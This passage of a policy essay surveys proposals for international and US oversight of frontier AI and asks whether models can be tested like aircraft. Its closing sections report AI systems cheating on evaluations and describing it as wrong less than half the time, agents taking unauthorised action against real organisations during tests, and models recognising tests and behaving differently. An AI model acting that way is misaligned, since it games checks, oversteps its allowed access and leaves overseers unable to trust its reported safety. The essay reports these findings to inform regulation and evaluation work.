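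The most official request came on 21 September from 22 leaders, representing 20 countries and the European Commission. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published on the website of the President of the Republic of Finland, they called for companies to accept compulsory testing before release. They also asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when models crossed certain capability thresholds. The wording is cautious, and the statement doesn't mention a power to stop anything. The United States and China did not sign, and Britain and France were not among the original signatories.

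Carney, who did sign, had proposed a global "technology stability" body. *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) reports that leaders and their aides described the United States as reluctant to address the risks. Trump soon confirmed this when he told the General Assembly on 22 September that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI, according to *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026).

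Altman and Amodei addressed the Security Council the next day. Amodei asked governments to agree that AI must not build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common testing standards. France's foreign minister compared the moment to the dawn of the atomic age. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, replied that worries about control were no reason to constrain AI with a "new global governance structure". AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) also reports that China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against forming a "clique" and making other countries take sides. He didn't name Altman's forum, but the warning seems to apply to it.

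On 9 November nine governments and nine companies signed a declaration in Paris. Britain, France and Japan joined this time, along with OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not Google or Meta. In Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and the publication of results that are not sensitive. Companies are to follow safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, and those authorities remain responsible for oversight. The declaration creates no new agency. The signatories also committed to information sharing, incident reporting and early warning systems, but left open whether a "cooperation mechanism" would help.

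### What the UN's two bodies can do

The UN already has two bodies devoted to AI. Neither is the beginning of a regulator, though people sometimes mistake them for one. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members and collects evidence. Its co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, left policy recommendations out of its first report because they thought these would politicise its work. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting, and all 193 member states came to its first session in Geneva in July 2026. A second will follow in New York in May 2027.

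Neither body can inspect a company, demand information from it or write a binding rule. Their mandates are also short. Tanner and colleagues note that the panel has three years and that the dialogue currently has permission to meet only once more.

The panel and the dialogue still have some value. Most countries have no frontier laboratory and little chance to examine one. The panel gives them the same evidence as everyone else, and the dialogue gives them a say. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council in November that governments should use both to build cooperation, starting with common minimum standards for frontier systems and common ways to verify risks. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he cited aviation, medicine and nuclear energy as technologies that people trust because governments held their makers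 to account.

A day earlier, at a summit in Barbados, Guterres had asked countries to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. His term was about to end. The AFP report *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (The Express Tribune, 2026) said international regulation looked like "little more than a pipe dream" while the United States and China competed for the lead.

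### Four institutions, or a certificate for countries

Scholars had been working on more detailed designs since 2023. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart, Trager and colleagues (2023) argued that "an IAEA for AI" combines several jobs that may need separate institutions. The table lists each of their four types of institution with the closest equivalent that existed or was under discussion by late 2026.

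| Institution | Its job | Precedent | Nearest thing in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Establish what experts agree on | The UN's climate panel | The UN scientific panel |
| Advanced AI Governance Organisation | Set standards, help countries adopt them, perhaps monitor compliance | The IAEA and the UN's civil aviation agency | The institution in the September statement |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Give poorer countries access to advanced AI | Gavi, which supplies vaccines | Altman's offer of access |
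| AI Safety Project | Bring researchers and computing power together to make AI safer | CERN | Shared testing tools under the Paris declaration |

Separating the jobs among four institutions makes sense, because a body whose success depends on spreading powerful models may be slow to restrict them. The IAEA has always had to promote nuclear technology as well as police it. But the most popular jobs are also the easiest to fund, so governments could set up three of the institutions and claim success without ever creating the one that checks compliance.

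In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues (2023) proposed an international AI organisation that would certify countries and leave the licensing of companies and models to national regulators. To keep its certificate, a country would have to adopt minimum safety rules and show that it enforced them. Certified countries would pass laws banning imports of products that contain AI from uncertified countries and sales of specialised chips to those countries.

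The method comes from three international bodies that already use it. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits national aviation authorities, and the United States won't let airlines start new routes from a country whose authority falls short. The International Maritime Organization sets rules for ships, which countries enforce when foreign vessels enter their ports. The third model is the Financial Action Task Force, which keeps a blacklist of countries.

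Suppose the company behind Heron, the imaginary model from earlier sections, is based in a country that loses its certificate because its regulator never checks anything. Businesses in certified countries can no longer sell products built on Heron, and the company can't buy new chips abroad. This gives the company a good reason to ask its government for a stricter regulator, which companies rarely do, and the international organisation doesn't have to send anyone to the company.

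This seems the most practical of the designs. National regulators would see company secrets, and the organisation would need far fewer staff than an inspectorate. But it depends on whether large markets will shut out an important partner. European countries might well do this to a small tax haven that hosts a reckless laboratory, but they seem very unlikely to give up American models because Congress had failed to pass a law. The organisation, knowing this, would probably find some way to certify the United States. The plan also leaves out military AI, which Trager and colleagues thought governments would be less willing to open to outsiders.

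### An agency to enforce a ban

Some campaigners consider standards irrelevant because they think nobody should build superintelligence until someone knows how to control it. *A Narrow Path* (2024), by Miotti and colleagues, proposes preventing its development for 20 years and creating an international body to oversee the rules.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned of extinction from AI, published a full draft treaty in late 2025. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher and colleagues propose a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, track the specialised chips they need, and prohibit research that could lead to superintelligence by other routes. Training Heron took 4.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 480 times the limit. The limit is also a hundredth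 of the threshold in Biden's executive order, so the treaty would stop companies from training replacements for many models already in use.

Such an agency would look for forbidden activity, much as the IAEA looks for diverted plutonium, which is a clearer task than deciding whether a model is safe enough. But the treaty would demand far more politically than the NPT, which let the leading powers keep their weapons, because it would require the leaders to stop first. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist.

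Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, another campaign group, would begin with national law. He wants every country to license AI companies, halt work on recursive self-improvement and bar companies that can't meet basic safety requirements from its market. A government could start without waiting for a treaty, though a small country that shut out a leading model would mostly hurt itself.

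### Two rivals, and an exemption that would swallow the rule

Supporters of an AI agency argue that the United States and China could agree to one despite their rivalry. The United States and the Soviet Union were worse enemies, and they still created the IAEA and backed the NPT.

That answer is only half right, because the superpowers cooperated to keep the bomb away from other countries, and neither had to stop building its own. According to the scientific panel's report, the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15%. An AI agency that exempted these two countries, as the NPT exempted the nuclear powers, would leave about 90% of that computing power unmonitored.

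A better precedent may be the treaty on intermediate-range missiles that Reagan and Gorbachev signed in 1987. Each country destroyed its own weapons and let the other station inspectors outside a missile plant. No international agency took part. But the treaty came after decades of talks and dealt with objects that inspectors could see. Vadim Kozyulin, a scholar at a Russian foreign ministry academy, thinks an IAEA for AI is unlikely because verification is practically impossible, according to Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026). Much depends on whether inspectors could count chips and training runs.

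For now the two governments have agreed on something much smaller, a channel for handling AI-related incidents. They decided to create it at their summit in September 2026, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). It resembles the hotline that Washington and Moscow installed in 1963, five years before they signed the NPT. Such a channel helps two governments avoid mistaking an accident for an attack, but it doesn't give either of them the right to inspect the other's laboratories.

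China is meanwhile building its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Twenty-nine countries, none of them Western, signed the agreement to establish it in July. Speakers at the July policy meeting thought it was more for show than a source of clear commitments. If it grows alongside an American forum, countries may have to choose between two organizations, neither of which inspects the country that founded it.

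### Private laboratories

Private companies build most frontier models, but this looks like the easiest obstacle to overcome in applying the IAEA model to AI. Critics of the comparison emphasize that governments controlled almost all nuclear material when the IAEA began, and that treaties bind states rather than companies. However, IAEA inspectors now visit privately owned plants, and OPCW inspectors visit private chemical factories. In both cases, the government signs the treaty and passes a law requiring companies to admit the inspectors.

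The United States has no such law for AI, so it can't promise foreign inspectors access that its own testers get only by agreement with the companies. A domestic regulator would therefore have to come first, or at least at the same time, which is one reason to doubt that an international agency could substitute for the national bodies that Amodei and Hassabis want.

Private ownership also affects who takes part in decisions. The IAEA's Board consists of governments. In Évian and Paris, company heads sat with prime ministers or signed beside them, and Altman's forum would have to govern the same firms whose models were its main inducement to join. These firms' knowledge is useful when governments draft a standard, but it would be unwise to give them a vote on whether they had met it.

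### What a bargain might contain

Under the NPT, countries that gave up the bomb could in return have reactors, which are useful without being weapons, and could expect inspectors to watch their neighbours. AI's useful abilities are harder to separate from its dangerous ones, because a model that helps to design vaccines may also help to design a virus, and a country that receives the full model receives both abilities.

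Still, many governments want help building their own AI capacity, which richer governments could supply. In the more than 1,500 written submissions the UN collected before the Geneva dialogue, governments were the only group to put this help first, while most other groups put safety first. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants at the Barbados summit wanted similar help, including shared regional pools of AI chips so that every country would have a basic level of computing power, and called for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control.

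An agency could offer countries subsidised computing power and access to capable models, through a supplier that could cut off misuse, if they adopted safety rules and let the agency check their data centres. This is closer to the IAEA's original bargain of 1957 than Altman's forum is, because the help would come from a common institution instead of at Washington's discretion.

The countries most likely to accept inspectors in exchange for subsidised chips have the least to give up. Few of them could train a frontier model, so their agreement would not slow the companies that can. They matter now as customers, and could matter later if laboratories moved there to escape stricter rules. No quantity of subsidised chips would persuade the United States or China to accept inspectors. They would need another reason, probably each country's fear that the other was about to build something neither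 could control.

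## The case against a new AI regulator

An international or domestic agency would need an act of Congress to inspect American laboratories, and much of Washington opposes creating a regulator at all. In 2026 the White House, the Speaker of the House and the head of Meta all argued against a regulator, or at least a strict one.

Some of the objections would rule out any new regulator. If existing law already covers the harms, or if companies will prevent them on their own, a new body would have little to do. The objections about delay and China count mainly against prior approval, a rule that keeps a model off the market until an official approves it. Even if those objections are right, a regulator could still require audits, incident reports and inspections.

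### Agencies that already exist

The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, published in March 2026, recommends that Congress "not create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI". It recommends relying instead on existing agencies with expertise in particular fields and on industry-led standards.

Leaving regulation to existing agencies makes sense for most uses of AI. The Food and Drug Administration already reviews software that reads medical scans, and it employs people who understand the consequences of missing a tumour. Bank supervisors understand lending, and road-safety officials understand brakes. A central AI agency would have to learn all these subjects or duplicate the work of people who already know them. It might also treat the same injury differently depending on whether a person or a program caused it.

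The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed the framework's reminder that existing law has no exception for AI. State attorneys general, including those of New Jersey and California, have recognised that they can already use broad laws on fraud, discrimination and consumer protection against people who misuse AI. Truth on the Market's *Guardrails, Not Roadblocks* (2026) makes a similar case for relying on the courts, which have often applied old principles to new technologies and, it argues, are less prone to capture than agencies.

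Some dangers, however, don't belong to any sector. When OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers during testing, no hospital, bank or carmaker was using them, so a sector regulator would have had no reason to be watching. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The White House AI Framework Represents Real Progress* supports the framework but notes that it omits transparency rules, safety testing and protection for whistleblowers at frontier companies. California and New York already have laws of this kind, but the White House wants to stop states from regulating AI development. If Congress followed all of the White House's recommendations, neither the states nor a new federal body would write rules for how companies build frontier models.

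The framework does ask Congress to give national security agencies enough technical skill to understand frontier models and plan for the risks. That is a real concession, but technical skill would not give the agencies authority over the models. In June, the Commerce Department found some authority in export-control law, which it used against Anthropic. Congress had written that law for another purpose, but it allowed the government to act on the model without a new agency. By then, according to the Institute for Law & AI, senior officials who had spent months dismissing the security risks had even considered compulsory licensing modelled on the FDA's.

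Even some opponents of licensing disliked the administration's approach. In *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI*, Cato's Londoño (2026) argued that it might be worse than an "FDA for AI", under which a company would at least know which office had its application.

Cato does not oppose every federal law, either. In October, Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, proposed mandatory safety standards, continuous independent testing and accountability for developers (Stiffler, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*). Londoño (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, replied that a federal framework could help both consumers and industry, but only as a single statute that overrides state laws, because a patchwork of them is costly and confusing. That argument supports national rules but does not settle who should enforce them. Americans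 for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* accepts a narrow override if the federal rules are strong. The order matters because Congress might cancel the state laws first and never replace them.

### Who knows enough to write the rules

A group of senators produced 31 pages on AI in May 2024, and a House task force published its principles that December after almost a year of work. House Speaker Mike Johnson recounted these efforts on 29 September 2026 and said that much of the work was already obsolete (transcript, *Speaker Johnson Addresses Press Following Meeting with President Trump*). Two weeks earlier, he had called Congress "less qualified than the people who are pushing this frontier" (Phifer, *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*, 2026).

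Obsolete rules can do harm. If an agency had written its tests in 2024 for chatbots that answered questions, companies would still have to pass them, and might design products to suit them, while the dangers moved to agents that act on their own. Federal rules take a long time to change, and companies that have already paid to comply often have little interest in changing them.

Even defining what a rule prohibits can be difficult. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) asks whether proposals to pause recursive self-improvement would prohibit a company from letting a coding agent improve its training software, or run experiments and pick the best results. A ban on these uses would cover much of the ordinary work at a leading laboratory, but a ban that allowed them might not achieve its purpose.

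Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from California, sees a more basic problem than slow officials. In a Washington Post opinion piece, *AI doesn’t need a regulator. It needs a referee*, Liccardo (2026) argued that traditional regulation won't contain AI's risks because nobody can see clearly how a neural network reaches its results. Even the laboratories can't predict or explain everything their models do. Officials could order a company to stop its agents from emptying bank accounts, but a clever criminal might still talk an agent into doing it.

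But if the developer doesn't understand the model either, its decision to release the model deserves less trust, and the case for outside review gets stronger. A regulator also doesn't have to know more than the company. Boeing knew far more about the 787 than the FAA did, but the FAA could still demand test results and withhold the certificate until it got them. A regulator does need enough skill to notice when the evidence is weak, which the FAA failed to do with the 787's battery.

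Lorica is cautious about new regulation and prefers existing laws, and he expects government agencies to struggle to hire enough experts. But he doesn't think companies can grade their own work, and would like something closer to Underwriters Laboratories, a private organisation with a long history of testing how electrical products fail. Americans for Responsible Innovation replies that no market for independent checks on AI exists yet, so the government would have to do the checking first, gradually hand it over to private firms it had approved, and keep the power to act if they failed.

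The knowledge objection is most convincing as an argument about timing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined a proposal that OpenAI published in June and found that it spelled out the override of state laws in far more detail than the measurement methods, the thresholds or the institutions that would do the assessing. Most of those don't exist yet. Writing pass marks into a statute before anyone has good tests would be a mistake, but the lack of tests is a weak reason to oppose a body that would develop them, since without one Congress will probably know as little in three years as it does now.

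### The cost of waiting

David Sacks compared a government AI regulator to a department of motor vehicles, with models queued for review, according to 张's report *Meta扎克伯格曾私下致电特朗普* in the Chinese business outlet Wallstreetcn. Blake Scholl, founder of the aircraft company Boom Supersonic, has compared such a regulator to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which critics blame for the small number of new American reactors.

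Both comparisons rest on officials' incentives. An official will face a congressional hearing for approving a product that kills people, but not for delaying one that would have saved as many, because nobody can identify the people who died without it. So a cautious agency will tend to wait too long, even if everyone in it is honest and competent.

The cost is real, and a rough calculation shows when it is worth paying. Suppose Heron, the imaginary model from earlier sections, would help hospitals to prevent 500 more deaths a month than the model they already use. A 30-day delay then costs about 500 lives. Suppose also that a disaster made possible by Heron would kill a million people. The delay saves more lives than it costs if it cuts the chance of that disaster by more than

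500 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.0005, or one in 2,000.

That is a small reduction, and a decent review might well achieve it. But if the worst thing Heron could do was kill 1,000 people, the review would have to cut the chance by 50 percentage points, say from 60% to 10%, which is absurd. Nobody knows the true figures, but the arithmetic suggests that prior review makes sense only for a few models with catastrophic risks, and would be a bad way to regulate ordinary software.

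A review needn't delay a release, either. Heron's developer spent three months on its own tests before release, and an outside review in the third month would have caused a delay only if it found something wrong. The DMV problem arises when reviewers fall behind, and a law can deal with this by letting the company go ahead after a set deadline.

On 29 September, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, tried to pass a bill that would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable standards. Developers would have had to give the board access to a new model at least 45 days before release. Warner asked for unanimous consent, which a single senator can refuse, and Ted Cruz of Texas refused it. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), Cruz said the bill gave too much authority to the board and the department,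 and that he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He was objecting to the agency's discretion more than to the 45 days, and involving judges would probably slow the process.

The nuclear comparison also supports a narrower conclusion than it seems to. Devanney, a critic of American nuclear regulation, describes how to make the NRC more like the FAA, and notes that an FAA employee almost certainly never inspected the last 737 you flew on. On that view, the problem is the way the NRC regulates, and the FAA offers a better model. Guerra and Khlaaf, writing for the AI Now Institute, defend nuclear licensing and its safety thresholds. They warn that using nuclear power to develop generative AI exposes the public to more radiation risk without a clear benefit.

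### A month's lead over China

In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay published in August, Mark Zuckerberg proposed distributing superintelligence widely instead of centralising it. He wrote that any policy that slowed American releases "even by a month" could put American leadership at risk while foreign models raced ahead. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) adds that he was more worried about centralisation than about any of the specific risks that others discuss. Mike Johnson said more bluntly on CNN in September that "China will overlap us" if the government starts to regulate, according to Murphy's *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question* (2026).

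If American AI models lead Chinese ones by only weeks, a month's regulatory delay could lose American developers a customer. A foreign company that builds its products on a Chinese model may not switch back when the American one is released.

But while outsiders test Heron, its developer can keep using it to build the next model, so delaying the release would lose the United States some sales but few of its abilities. Amodei's proposed speed limit on recursive self-improvement would slow the research itself, so the China objection applies fully to that proposal, at least until China accepts a similar limit.

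Some rules would protect the American lead. A regulator could require companies to guard their models' weights, since a foreign government that steals them gets the result of years of work at once. Josh Hawley called in September for mandatory testing before release on national security grounds. Zuckerberg's preference for open-weight models is in some tension with his argument, because Chinese developers can download those models as easily as Americans can. He would presumably answer that the world will use open models whoever makes them, so it is better for them to be American.

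Meta also has a stake in how AI is regulated. Zuckerberg wants "close proactive collaboration" between the laboratories and the government instead of a rigid timetable for reviews. Citizen Digital's *Meta pushes global AI vision amid race with OpenAI, Anthropic and China* noted that flexible rules for open models would give Meta an advantage over OpenAI and Anthropic.

In mid-August White House officials told Trump and several companies about their plan for a body like FINRA that would test models before release. The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026), citing Business Insider, reports that Zuckerberg raised objections in a phone call with Trump in the week of 17 August. A senior White House official said Zuckerberg opposed the regulator, but another source said that Trump had placed the call and that Zuckerberg hadn't asked him to drop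 the plan, only to appoint people who shared his light-touch views. Meta declined to comment. The second account may be the more interesting one, because a regulator run by people who doubt the need for it would do little.

### Leaving it to the companies

Johnson's main answer to the September calls for regulation was that companies have a "corporate responsibility" to make their products safe and can stop work whenever they like. He opposed an emergency moratorium but said that some guardrails were necessary and that he would call the House back for a vote "if we had a solution". By the end of the month he hoped the guardrails would be voluntary, according to *'I hope it's voluntary'* (Stan, 2026).

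Others in Trump's circle agreed. Saunders (2026), in *AIPolitics 29*, collected their statements from a single weekend. Sacks told the companies to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission", and Kevin Hassett, one of Trump's economic advisers, wanted the private sector to run any slowdown. Sacks had already suggested voluntary ratings like Hollywood's film ratings, which he thought had kept the government from doing something more intrusive. The accord of 29 September took the same approach, and Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, traced the idea for it to a conversation involving Zuckerberg. Trump told reporters that the country should trust tech leaders to regulate themselves "because they're outstanding people."

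A better argument against a new regulator is that the law should instead make AI companies pay for the damage their models cause. A company knows its model best, can fix it fastest and earns the profit from it. If it is liable for the damage, it will look for dangers that no official has thought of. A regulator's approval can even weaken this incentive, if the company comes to treat passing the test as the end of its duty.

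The argument depends on the company having to pay, and the March framework would make that less likely. It would forbid states to penalise developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models. If a thief used Heron to empty bank accounts, a state could prosecute the thief but perhaps not fine Heron's developer. The White House doesn't say whether this would also block private lawsuits. Someone who uses a model for hacking or to make a biological weapon is a third party, so the rule would weaken the companies' responsibility for two of the dangers that worry people most.

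Lorica also sees practical difficulties. When an AI product causes harm, a court has to separate faults in the model from mistakes by the business that deployed it. Compulsory insurance might help, but insurers have almost no history to use in pricing a rare disaster.

Politicians from both parties rejected the idea that companies could manage alone. Spencer Cox, Utah's Republican governor, opposed a moratorium but said Washington needed "a much bigger role". Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat who supported Warner's bill, asked whether companies heading for the largest stock-market listings in history would put safety ahead of the share price. Competition between the companies is some reason to share his doubt.

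Liability and regulation can also work together. Knowing what a competent regulator expected would help a court decide whether a company took reasonable care, and incident reports would help a victim's lawyer. In September, for example, Senate negotiators had a draft that combined a legal duty of care for AI companies with a government power to block unsafe models, and that would have overridden state AI laws (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

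### A referee instead of a regulator

Liccardo tries to address these objections in his own plan without leaving everything to the companies. His referee would compare products already on the market and reward the safest, whereas a regulator sets a standard that a product must meet before sale. He said in May that he was introducing a bill to give this job to CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office.

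CAISI would define the industry's best practice for each category of risk, such as cybersecurity or privacy, and identify the frontier models that meet it. Those models would get a safe harbour, meaning protection from liability under state law, for that category only. As companies improved, CAISI would raise the standard. Banks, drug makers and other businesses that use AI would still answer to their usual regulators.

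Suppose three companies submit models, and testers try 1,000 times to get help from each with a biological weapon. Heron gives useful help twice, a second model five times and a third 90 times. CAISI might set the limit at five. The developers of Heron and the second model would then be protected from state liability for that risk, and the third company would have a strong reason to reduce its number. No company would have to wait for permission to release a model, so the objections about delay and China would mostly not apply.

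The plan's weakness is that even the best model may be unsafe. Two successes in 1,000 attempts could be too many, but Heron's developer would still have its protection. If someone then used Heron to cause an epidemic, the victims might be unable to sue under state law. The plan also relies on the sort of tests that Liccardo considers unreliable, and a mistake in the ranking would protect a company that hadn't earned it. He could fairly answer that ranking models is easier than certifying one as safe, and that a mistake wouldn't keep anything useful off the market.

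The value of the safe harbour depends on how much liability it removes. Liccardo expects states to get tougher on AI companies, which would make it more attractive. If Congress instead limited every developer's liability under state law, as the White House recommended in March, the safest company would gain much less from meeting the referee's standard.

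## Whether AI can be tested and tracked as aircraft and uranium are

Liccardo's referee would need tests good enough to rank models, an agency like the FAA would need tests that could justify stopping one, and an IAEA for AI would need something to count. Aircraft engineers have had decades to develop their tests, and nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium. AI has no tests or measures as mature, although the FAA and the IAEA also rely less on exact measurement than people tend to assume.

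### One failure in a billion hours

FAA rules require that any system failure likely to destroy an airliner be "extremely improbable". The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a guide for manufacturers, puts this at about one in a billion per flight hour. No single fault may cause such a failure.

Nobody proves that figure by flying, since one aircraft would need about 114,000 years to fly a billion hours. Engineers calculate it from the parts. Suppose an aircraft can fly on either of two pumps, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing in a given hour. The chance that both fail in the same hour is

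1/100,000 × 1/100,000 = 1 in 10 billion,

which meets the target. The multiplication works only if the pumps fail independently, so engineers also have to look for shared causes, such as a fire that would destroy both.

AI developers can't calculate the chance that all of a model's safeguards will fail together. They use several layers of protection, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests and adding a filter that checks its answers. But nobody knows how often the same request would get past both, so multiplying the two failure rates could make the model look much safer than it is. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment that drew on more than 100 experts, concluded that computer scientists cannot yet give robust numerical assurances that a model will avoid a particular harmful behaviour.

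Testing the whole model gives only a loose upper limit on how often it fails. By a statistical rule of thumb, if *n* independent tests produce no failures, we can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 3/*n*. If Heron, the imaginary model from earlier sections, refused 1,000 test requests for help with a weapon, its failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000. If real users made 100,000 such requests a year, Heron could help with 300 of them. This estimate assumes that the test requests resemble the real ones.

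The FAA doesn't require a probability for everything, however. For some cabin safety equipment it has found no way to calculate one, because so many things can affect an emergency evacuation, so it requires particular design features or demonstrations instead. An AI regulator could likewise require a particular filter or restrict who may use a model. The lack of a probability therefore seriously hinders certification but doesn't rule it out.

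A bigger difference is that the FAA approves one fixed design for one kind of use, while a general-purpose model has countless uses and small changes can affect how it behaves. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which researchers adjusted models to sound warmer. The models' rates of errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, but their benchmark scores stayed about the same.

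### Tests that wear out

A benchmark is "saturated" when the best models score so similarly that it can no longer tell them apart. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured this by dividing the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the uncertainty in that gap. They call the result R and calculate

saturation = exp(−R²),

which runs from 0 to 1. If the best model scores 92%, the fifth-best scores 90% and the uncertainty is 4 points, R is 0.5 and saturation is 0.78, which they class as high.

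Of the 60 benchmarks in one study, 29 had high or very high saturation. Older benchmarks were more likely to be saturated, and those written by experts took longer to saturate. Keeping the questions private made little difference, but only four of the 60 were private, so this is weak evidence against Hassabis's plan to keep tests secret. Secrecy would still stop developers from training models on the answers.

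When models already score near the maximum on a test of a dangerous skill, the test still shows that they have the skill, but it can't show how much more dangerous the next model is. Researchers also often leave out the margin of error. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation problems, cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

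Cheating can make the margin enormous. In June, while the White House was restricting GPT-5.6, METR (2026) tried to measure a version of it called GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks, so the answer depended on how METR scored those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon |
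|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours, with a 95% range of 13 to 11,400 |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours |

METR did not consider any of these results "a robust measurement", according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. If a law had set a limit of 100 hours, whether the model passed would have depended only on the scoring rule.

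Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) checked several models for cheating, and every one attempted it at least some of the time. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that when models were asked afterwards about what they had done, they described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI's staff read the records by hand and believe that no successful cheating has inflated their published results. But reading records by hand takes time, and testers working to a 30-day deadline would have little of it.

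Testing an AI can endanger outsiders, whereas a test flight mainly endangers its crew, who have agreed to the risk. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a routine test of hacking ability. AISI's *Incident Report* says that agents under test had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

### Models that recognise a test

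A language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, and may then behave differently during them. An aircraft flies the same way whether or not an inspector is aboard. A closer comparison is Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software recognised an emissions test and cut pollution only while it lasted, though Volkswagen's engineers had to write that software.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a simple classifier to tell test prompts from ordinary ones using the internal activity of each of six models. Given one prompt of each kind, the classifier would pick out the test prompt more than 70% of the time for every model, compared with 50% for guessing. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports the same phenomenon across 37 open models.

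A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, though not necessarily. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that remarked on being tested refused more requests and got inflated safety scores. It also cites an experiment in which altering a model's internal representation of being tested changed how often the model complied with harmful requests. This is good evidence of causation, at least for the models in the experiment.

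A correction to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's safety report on that model, states that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. A regulator should therefore trust bad results more than good ones, which makes tests more useful for stopping a model than for certifying it. If a model helps a tester design a weapon, the danger is probably real, but a model that refuses may do so only during tests.

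The IAPS policy paper *Evaluation Awareness* recommends keeping models' written reasoning readable, giving outside testers standard access, and strengthening safeguards after release. Readable reasoning is worth protecting, but AISI found that models often cheated without saying so in their reasoning.

### Safety cases, retests and incident reports

Supporters of certification can reply that the FAA doesn't rely on testing alone either. Its guide says that exhaustive testing of a complex system may be impossible, because nobody can list every state the system might be in. The manufacturer may then use "development assurance", which means setting out the system's requirements, checking that they are complete, and verifying that the design meets each one.

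The safety case that Marcus wanted in 2023 rests on a similar idea. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced such cases in 1965. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise AI researchers' versions, which mostly begin when a model is finished and argue that it is safe because testers found nothing wrong. They write that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". They want an AI safety case to begin before training and cover choices such as how to limit what a model learns about weapons. Otherwise it may become "paper safety", which only approves a decision the company has already made.

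Their criticism is right, but following their advice would be harder for AI than for aircraft. Engineers specify what each part of a flight-control system should do, whereas training gives a model abilities that nobody specified. A safety case for Heron could describe its training data, its safeguards and who may use it, but couldn't explain the model itself the way stress calculations explain a wing. A regulator would still learn much more from it than from a set of test scores.

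An AI model that changes after release needs to be tested again. A manufacturer that modifies a certified aircraft has to show that the modified design still complies. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that the European Union's code of practice for AI models requires a new assessment after a material change but lets developers decide which changes are material. A stricter rule could require a retest at fixed intervals and whenever a developer trains a model further or gives it powerful new tools. This would add heavily to the workload of the few people able to do the testing.

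Incident reporting is the easiest part of aviation safety to copy, because it doesn't depend on tests that resemble real use. Kwon and Casper found that California's frontier AI law, SB 53, gave companies 15 days to report a serious incident, while New York's RAISE Act gave them 72 hours. AISI's account of its own mishap shows that testers can disclose an embarrassing failure quickly. But aviation investigators learn from thousands of small faults, while the first report of an AI-assisted epidemic would come after many people had already been harmed, so the law should require companies to report near misses as well as harm.

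### Before and after release

Heron's engineers could use the model for up to three months before customers saw it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warned early on that there appeared to be no rules for this internal use. Internal versions often have fewer safeguards, according to Kwon and Casper, and may be able to read a company's private code or start training runs. Customers and outside researchers can't notice problems with a model they have never used.

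SB 53 and the RAISE Act both cover internal use and require quarterly summaries of it, but Kwon and Casper note that the laws leave important words such as "extensively" undefined. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would do less about internal use. Its penalties apply only when a company releases a model to outsiders, so a company could use a dangerous model internally for years without facing them.

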